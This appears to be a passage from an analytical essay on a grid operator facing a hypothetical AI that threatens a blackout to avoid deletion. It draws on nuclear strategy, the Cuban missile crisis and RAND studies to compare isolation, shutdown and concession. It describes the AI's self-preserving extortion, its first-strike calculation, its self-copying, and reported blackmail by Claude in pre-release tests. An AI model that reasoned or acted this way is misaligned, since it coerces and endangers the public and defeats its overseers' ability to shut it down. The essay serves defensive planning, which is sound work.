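In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to think so. Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*. Because shooting first gives an advantage, a small suspicion on each side can become a reason to shoot.

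Nuclear planners worried that a precaution could look like the start of an attack. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack.

In the grid case, police cars outside the data centre or an unusual order for portable generators could have the same effect. Suppose the AI counts being deleted as a loss of *L*. If it waits, it expects the operator to shut it down with probability *x*. If it blacks out the region first, the confusion gives it a 30% chance of escaping, so it still faces a 70% chance of deletion. The blackout also costs it 10 units, because every government will then hunt for any remaining copies. The AI does better by attacking first if *xL* is greater than 0.7*L* + 10, which means

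*x* > 0.7 + 10/*L*.

If *L* is 100, the AI attacks once it thinks a shutdown is more than 80% likely. An AI that starts with an estimate of 50% might wait at first, then see police cars, raise its estimate to 90% and open the breakers. Meanwhile, the operator may notice the AI testing its access to another substation and bring the shutdown forward, even though both sides would have preferred to wait.

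If *L* is only 20, the threshold rises to 1.2, which no probability can reach, so the AI never gains by attacking first. The developer might reduce *L* by offering to stop the AI but store a copy instead of deleting it. This promise is easy to keep, but the AI might not believe it, and an AI that needs to be running to achieve its aim may see little difference between storage and deletion.

Reciprocal fear therefore applies to an AI facing deletion only if three conditions hold. The AI has to treat deletion as a loss, either in itself or because it would stop the AI from finishing something else. It has to expect a blackout to improve its chances, and it has to notice the preparations while it still has time to act. There is some evidence for the first condition, since Vox mentions that versions of Claude resorted to blackmail to preserve themselves in pre-release tests. Those tests were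 staged and don't show what a different AI would do with control of a grid.

The second condition is the weakest in this case. A nuclear first strike can destroy the weapons the other side would use to retaliate, but a blackout doesn't stop anyone from walking into the data centre and unplugging the AI. The blackout could even cut the AI's connections. If the chance of escaping is only 5%, the threshold for *L* = 100 rises from 80% to 105%, and the AI never gains by attacking first. The fear is better founded if the blackout would stop the police and the operator from coordinating, which is another reason to give them radios that work without the grid.

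The operator can also shorten the time between the first visible sign that a shutdown is coming and the shutdown. At Colonial, employees trained to stop the pipeline were already on duty, so they could stop it without visible preparation. A data centre could keep somebody on every shift who knows which cables to pull and has been authorised in advance to pull them. If the police have to come, they can arrive as the links go down instead of an hour earlier.

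### If the AI has spread around the world

The staff of one data centre cannot shut down an AI that has copies in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, examines three extreme measures, chosen because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and quickly, with effects around the world. The paper assumes that an AI is spreading globally and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and the American government, a far worse threat than a regional blackout.

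One measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The explosions create an *electromagnetic pulse*, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's field strength to a tenth, and large data centres may be similarly protected.

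Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the pulses could wreck the power grids that people would need to fight any copies of the AI that survived.

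Governments could shut down the internet to try to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this. One is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct data, but many of those companies are outside the United States. Another is to shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

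The third way is to disconnect cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though private cables and satellites would still carry some. All three methods would also disrupt hospitals, banks and utilities, and none would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to do that without using the internet to coordinate.

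The last measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. This second kind might run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other measures. But a program independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might escape control itself, and strict limits might make it too weak to win. Nobody has built one for this purpose, so its advantages are speculative.

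Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't offer a reliable response, and that governments should prevent such a crisis and plan joint action beforehand. His study doesn't assess cutting power to data centres, because the effect is local, but he suggests that authorities who know where the targets are might prefer it to an electromagnetic pulse. For the grid operator, this makes the first 27 minutes of copying more important than any global measure, because the AI is much harder to stop once a copy is outside the building.

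### Doing the intruder's work for it

One objection to cutting off the power is that the operator would cause the harm it is trying to prevent. This objection is strongest when the intruder only wants disruption. A hostile state posing as an AI, for example, could get the blackout it wanted without having to reveal how much of the grid it controls. A policy of shutting down after every threat would also let anyone with an email account cut off a city's power by sending a threat.

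In the grid case, however, the AI needs the threat of a blackout to protect its accounts and its data centre, so a planned outage reduces what it has to bargain with. The planned outage can also be much smaller than the one the AI threatens. At 02:00 the region might use 1,500 megawatts. If the operator keeps the 600 megawatts for critical customers connected, a four-hour outage deprives everybody else of 3,600 megawatt-hours. A full blackout at the evening peak, when the region uses 3,000 megawatts, would cut off the same amount of electricity in 72 minutes.

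People also have time to prepare for a planned outage. Hospitals can fill their fuel tanks, and people who rely on medical equipment at home can move somewhere with power. Crews can be at the substations with clean relays before the power is cut, and the generators are less likely to be damaged than in a sudden collapse. However, a public announcement can cause panic buying and reveals to the AI when the crews will arrive. The operator might warn vulnerable customers directly, a few hours ahead, and describe the work to everybody else as emergency maintenance, which would be true.

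Whether the outage is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. On the earlier estimate, refusing carried a 21.5% chance of a £100 million blackout, an expected cost of £21.5 million. Suppose a four-hour outage costs £10 million and lets crews fit enough clean relays to reduce that chance to 5%. The total expected cost is then £15 million, which is £6.5 million less than refusing without the outage. If the crews could make the same changes with the power on, the operator should keep it on and save the £10 million.

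If restarting takes a day and the planned outage costs £30 million, the total rises to £35 million and the operator would have done better to leave the power on. Colonial stopped in fifteen minutes but then took days to establish what was safe to restart. A grid operator should decide that before it disconnects anyone, by listing which relays the crews will replace, which tests the replacements must pass, and who will order the power turned back on.

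## Choosing and ordering the responses

The last example compared a planned outage only with refusal. An operator with 48 hours has other choices too, and it needs the same figures for each to compare them fairly. The figures below are assumptions about the invented grid case, and a real operator would use its own.

### The same figures for every response

A regional blackout costs £100 million. After the demonstration, the engineers estimated a 0.43 chance that the AI has wide control. The chance that it acts if the operator simply refuses is 0.5. Isolation costs £8 million in crews and disrupted business, and works with probability 0.7 if staff cut the links in stages or 0.9 if they cut them all at once. Shutting down the service for about a day costs £30 million and leaves 5% of the risk. Conceding costs £5 million, and the AI keeps its promise with probability 0.6.

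If isolation fails or the shutdown misses something, an AI with wide control is assumed to attack for certain, because it no longer has a bargain to protect. A broken promise also means a blackout. The expected loss from each response is then

cost of the response + (chance of wide control × chance that the AI acts × £100 million).

For isolation in stages, this is 8 + (0.43 × 0.3 × 100), or £20.9 million. The table gives the results in millions of pounds. The middle column raises the chance of wide control to 0.9 and the chance of acting after a refusal to 0.8. The last column shows the results under the first estimates if fast restoration halves the cost of a blackout.

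| Response | First estimates | Control 0.9, acting 0.8 | First estimates, blackout costs £50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and do nothing else | 21.5 | 72.0 | 10.8 |
| Isolate in stages | 20.9 | 35.0 | 14.5 |
| Isolate all at once | 12.3 | 17.0 | 10.2 |
| Shut down the service | 32.2 | 34.5 | 31.1 |
| Concede | 22.2 | 41.0 | 13.6 |

In the first estimates, the costs of refusing, isolating in stages and conceding are within £1.3 million of each other. All the inputs are guesses, so this difference is too small to justify choosing one of the three over the others. Isolating all at once is estimated to be more than £8 million cheaper than any of them.

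Refusal is the worst option if the threat is probably real. The cost of a shutdown hardly changes with the probability of a real threat, because the operator pays most of it whether or not the AI could have done anything. At a probability of 0.9, shutdown is slightly cheaper than isolating in stages, so an operator that is nearly sure the threat is real and can't isolate quickly could reasonably choose it. But shutdown would be better than isolating all at once only if the blackout cost more than about £490 million.

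If power can be restored quickly, simply refusing does almost as little harm as the best form of isolation. This assumes the AI can cause only one blackout, which is doubtful while it still has access.

The operator can also work out how likely wide control has to be before isolation is worthwhile. If a blackout costs £100 million and there is a 0.5 chance that the AI acts, refusing alone is cheapest when the chance of wide control is below 0.2, and isolating all at once is cheapest when it is above 0.2. Conceding is never the cheapest response, whatever the chance of wide control.

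Conceding looks even worse if the AI is likely to repeat its demand. Suppose that if no blackout follows the first concession, the AI repeats its demand with probability 0.8, and the operator concedes again on the same terms. The second payment adds £3.3 million to the expected loss, and the risk that the AI breaks its second promise adds £8.3 million. The total expected loss is then £33.8 million, more than the cost of shutting down the service.

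### How much risk justifies giving way

Daniel Ellsberg, an American analyst, lectured on threats of this kind in 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the published lecture, describes a game in which the victim chooses to resist or comply and the threatener chooses to accept the result or punish the victim.

The victim's decision depends on a ratio. Let *B* be the loss from punishment, *C* the cost of complying and *p* the chance of punishment after resisting. A victim that complies loses *C*, while one that resists loses *pB* on average. Resisting is better as long as *pB* is less than *C*, which means

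*p* < *C*/*B*.

The ratio *C*/*B* is the *critical risk*, the highest chance of punishment at which resisting still makes sense. In the grid case it is 5/100, or 5%. The chance of a blackout after a refusal is 21.5%, so in this simple version the operator should concede.

But the simple version assumes that complying ends the danger. If the chance of a blackout after complying is *q*, the expected loss from complying is *C* + *qB*, and the critical risk rises to *C*/*B* + *q*. The AI has wide control with probability 0.43 and breaks its promise with probability 0.4, so *q* is 0.172. The critical risk is then 22.2%, and refusing is very slightly better than complying. If the probability of wide control is 0.9, the critical risk is 41%, but the chance of a blackout after a refusal is 72%, so complying would be better than refusing without taking any other action.

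A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the threatener, and Ellsberg lists four ways to make it more believable. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear to be irrational. An AI that plants an automatic trigger in the substations is binding itself. If nobody understands an AI's aims, the victim may already be unsure what would be rational for it, without the AI trying to create that doubt.

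Ellsberg later used critical risk to explain why American pressure worked on the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 but failed against North Vietnam. A coercer has to make its target perceive a risk higher than the target's critical risk. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), he argued that North Vietnam's leaders saw the struggle as vital, so they would have given way only if they were almost certain of disaster. They also doubted that the American public would support heavy bombing for long, so the risk they perceived was low.

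The same reasoning suggests that the grid operator shouldn't rely on counter-threats. If the AI regards its deletion as the loss of everything it wants, its critical risk may be as high as North Vietnam's. Isolating the AI doesn't depend on frightening it. The operator can also raise its own critical risk through preparation. For example, halving the damage from a blackout raises the operator's critical risk from 22.2% to 27.2%.

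A high critical risk doesn't guarantee that the operator will win. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* models nuclear crises in which neither side knows everything about the other. It reports inconsistencies in earlier analyses, several of which concluded that the more resolute state would prevail.

### What these sums leave out

The sums treat deaths and lost business as the same kind of loss. If a blackout would kill patients at home on ventilators, the operator can't deal with that risk just by adding a few million pounds to *B*. It has to find those patients and move them or give them generators, whatever else it decides.

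The answer also depends on whose losses the operator counts. Suppose a private utility bears only an eighth of the cost of a blackout, about the share implied by the estimates for Jaguar Land Rover. A blackout then costs the utility £12.5 million. Its expected cost is £2.7 million if it refuses and does nothing else, compared with £8.5 million if it isolates all at once. The utility would leave the region exposed, although isolation is much better for the region as a whole. A government could correct this by paying for isolation or making it compulsory.

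A single figure such as 0.43 also doesn't show how uncertain the engineers are. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) found that when the odds are unclear, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. An operator can show this uncertainty with a range. If the chance of wide control lies anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7, the expected loss from refusing is between £10 million and £35 million, while isolating all at once costs between £10 million and £15 million. A cautious operator therefore has an extra reason to isolate.

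The response can also change how likely the AI is to act. Visible preparations can make it more likely to attack first, and offering it a safe way out can make it less likely. Other intruders may also be watching. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that simple models describe a single encounter between two players, but in practice each player's choice can also send a signal to others.

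Ellsberg himself objected in 1970 that such models treat a conflict as a duel between two people. They leave out the politics and bureaucracy on each side, and they exaggerate how clearly the sides can signal to each other. In the grid case, the utility's directors, the regulator, the minister and the AI's developer may all want different things. There may also be several copies of the AI that disagree with each other.

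### Preparing, cutting and then refusing

Most of these responses can follow one another, so the operator can combine them. It can start preparing quietly as soon as the breakers move, while a negotiator keeps the AI talking. Isolation comes next and serves as the refusal. The operator keeps a planned shutdown in reserve in case isolation fails.

Suppose the demonstration took place at 09:00 on Monday, so the deadline is 09:00 on Wednesday. If the operator plans to cut the links at 03:00, it can do so on Tuesday, 18 hours after the demonstration, or on Wednesday, 42 hours after it. On Tuesday it may have crews at only half the substations, so suppose the cut works with probability 0.7. By Wednesday all the crews are in place and the probability is 0.9.

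Waiting gives the AI another day in which to notice. Let *d* be the chance that an AI with wide control attacks before the second night. Cutting on the first night has an expected loss of £20.9 million. Waiting has an expected loss of

12.3 + 38.7*d*,

in millions of pounds. The two are equal when *d* is about 0.22. The operator should therefore wait for the second night only if it thinks an early attack is less likely than that. If a crew member has already posted about the work online, it should go on the first night.

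Staff at the AI's data centre can cut its outside links at the same minute the substations are disconnected. Cutting them an hour earlier would give the AI a reason to attack while the substations were still connected, and cutting them an hour later would give it time to send out a full copy of itself. The owner has to agree in advance, or the government has to have the legal power ready, so somebody should start arranging both on Monday morning.

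After the cut, the negotiator can offer to keep the data centre's machines powered, but disconnected from outside networks, until a stated hour. The operator gives up little by doing this, and an AI that still has some hidden access gains a reason not to use it.

A shutdown is more useful as a fallback than as a first response. Suppose the operator isolates everything at once and, in half of the cases where that fails, discovers the failure in time to shut down. A successful late shutdown limits the expected loss to £35 million instead of £100 million. Having this fallback reduces the plan's expected loss from £12.3 million to £10.9 million, compared with £32.2 million for shutting down at the start.

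An operator would need to order its responses differently if the AI gave it 20 minutes' notice instead of 48 hours. Whoever was on shift would have to cut the links, and the operator would have to accept the lower chance of success. If local hospitals had no fuel, the operator might first guarantee the data centre's electricity for a day while tankers resupplied them, but it shouldn't promise to leave the accounts open.

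### Kennedy's middle step

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of a government choosing a middle step under a severe threat. On 14 and 15 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October and called together a group of advisers known as ExComm.

Kennedy kept the discovery of the Soviet missiles secret for most of a week and continued with his normal schedule, including campaign trips. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) explains that he feared the Soviets would finish the missiles faster if they knew he had found them. He also wanted to avoid a public panic before he had a response to announce. A grid operator has the same two reasons to prepare quietly.

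For the first two days, ExComm seriously discussed only a strike on the missile sites, a wider air strike and an invasion. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had raised the idea of a blockade on the first day, and support for it grew once civilian advisers learned that the military wanted a massive attack. In a straw vote on 20 October, the blockade won 11 to 6.

The blockade pressured the Soviets while leaving Kennedy free to order an attack later. An air strike would have been hard to reverse and might not have destroyed every missile. Ellsberg, who took part in the government's work on the crisis, recalled that the Americans counted about a third more missiles leaving Cuba than they had spotted on the island, so even accurate bombing would have missed some. An operator that thinks it has found all the AI's ways into its systems could be wrong by a similar margin.

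The blockade had its own weakness, because Kennedy had set no deadline. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned on 25 October that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing." The navy also enforced the blockade gently. It boarded a cargo ship, the *Marucla*, and let it continue after a brief inspection. According to Dixit and colleagues, this restraint helped encourage the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to ask for more. After offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, he publicly demanded that it also remove its missiles from Turkey.

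ExComm's members thought the change meant that hard-liners had put pressure on Khrushchev or that he might have lost control, but the Soviet leadership had discussed and approved both letters. The Americans also didn't know that the leadership had decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war.

On 27 October, air defences in Cuba shot down an American U-2. That night Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, gave the Soviet ambassador what amounted to an ultimatum, though he denied it was one. He also told him privately that the American missiles in Turkey would be gone soon after the crisis ended, but denied that this was part of a trade. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. The American government kept the promise about Turkey secret for years.

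The missiles in Turkey were obsolete, and the United States already wanted to replace them with a submarine, so giving them up did little to strengthen the Soviet Union. In the grid case, giving a few days of electricity to disconnected machines would be a similar concession.

The crisis's peaceful end doesn't show that Kennedy's course was safe. Ellsberg cites research showing that many ExComm members had put the risk of nuclear war at around one in three, and he thought it irresponsible to press on with such expectations. He also lists conditions that favoured Kennedy. The demand was clear, the Soviet government could meet it without endangering its own survival, and the leaders had trusted ways of talking to each other. An operator dealing with an unknown AI may have none of these. But a successful cut would take away the AI's control of the breakers, an advantage Kennedy lacked because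 his blockade couldn't remove the missiles already in Cuba.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Kennedy knew who had put the missiles in Cuba, but an operator or government facing an AI may not know who is responsible. Smith and colleagues studied that problem in four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

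In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit American vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, including water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who had done it. The second half was set one week later, when investigators had traced the attack to AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. Their motives were unknown, and they didn't communicate.

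The four groups had 50 places in all. Current or former government officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33. The last group was all officials, while the third included only one.

Participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response and preparations to stop Chinese action around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible because the United States couldn't mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

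They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In the grid case, cutting the substations off from outside networks is one such step, because it works about as well against a criminal gang or a foreign state as against an AI. Threatening to cut off the data centre's electricity is not, because it might have no effect on a gang that doesn't use the data centre.

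Participants in every exercise wanted to shut down infected or vulnerable systems, but they didn't know which ones. They had no list of the infrastructure most at risk and no instructions for disconnecting it, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. That list has broad categories such as "energy", without specifying which systems to disconnect. Participants also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, since private companies own most of the equipment and some of it comes from abroad.

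A utility could prepare its part of that list from the map of connections it draws up for isolation, adding the room, the cable and who has the key. The government could then combine the companies' lists. The combined list would be extremely useful to an attacker, so it should stay on paper or on computers that have never been connected to a network.

The exercises are better evidence of what decision-makers would lack than of which response would work. In two hours of discussion, participants can discover that a list is missing, but they can't learn whether a shutdown would have stopped the agents. They didn't have to choose between conceding and refusing, because the agents never made a demand. They said they would need to understand a rogue AI's motives before they could communicate with it.

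### Who may act, and when

Gruetzemacher divides his ranked measures into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most one facility, Class 1 measures restrict networks or groups of data centres, and Class 2 is the widespread shutdown of power and production.

He expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An AI that one data centre can't contain has probably spread to many places, so shutting down two or three more may not help.

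He also separates accidents from deliberate resistance. For accidents, he recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic measures that stop a process quickly and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings pass a safety limit. Against an AI that is resisting, he recommends escalation, in which people authorise each measure and keep it in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

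The AI in the grid case is resisting, so his scheme calls for escalation. In the comparison above, though, isolating in stages was much worse than isolating all at once. The operator can keep the levels of severity but carry out each measure it chooses in full. Cutting all the links at once is one such measure, and a planned outage is the next level up.

Gruetzemacher would set the threshold for each class of response at roughly the amount of damage that the response would cause. This prevents a government from shutting down a country to stop a minor nuisance. But if officials count only damage that has already happened, the rule triggers a response too late in an extortion case. The AI's demonstration has caused almost no damage, and the threatened £100 million of damage would come all at once, so the operator has to count the damage it expects.

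Even then, the threshold is hard to use during an emergency. The operator should isolate if the chance of wide control exceeds 0.2, based on the figures above. But the engineers' estimate could be 0.14 or 0.43 depending on their starting guess, so two competent teams could choose opposite responses to the same event. Trigger criteria work better if they describe something staff can see, as in this example.

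| What staff see | What they do | Who can order it without asking |
|---|---|---|
| A message claims control, but nothing has happened | Save the logs, check the work schedule and contact AI developers | The engineer on shift |
| A breaker opens on a command nobody can explain | Send out crews and set an hour for cutting every link | The control-room supervisor |
| The AI attacks early or the plan leaks | Cut every link immediately | The control-room supervisor |
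| Commands still reach breakers after the cut | Disconnect customers in blocks chosen beforehand | The control-room supervisor, within limits the government has approved |
| A data centre's owner refuses to disconnect the AI | Order the disconnection | A minister |

The staff on duty in the control room should have the authority to act. Colonial's employees could stop their pipeline without permission, and a control-room supervisor needs similar authority to isolate a grid. The company also has to promise not to punish a supervisor who follows the criteria and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise the supervisor will probably phone a manager first, perhaps on a line that the AI is listening to.

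Full automation would be faster still, and Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could move faster than people can decide. But a false alarm would cost the same £8 million as a real isolation, and an intruder could set off false alarms on purpose to exhaust the crews. He considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a mistake would do so much damage.

Plans should also cover what happens if nobody senior answers. Gruetzemacher suggests that rules may be needed for going ahead with even a Class 2 shutdown when the people who control the infrastructure cannot be reached. A single grid company can choose isolation as a much milder default, because customers keep their power even if the company isolates by mistake.

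Delay amounts to complying with this AI, so the company can make action the default. It can order the crews to cut the links at 03:00 on the second night unless the chief executive cancels the order with the right code word.
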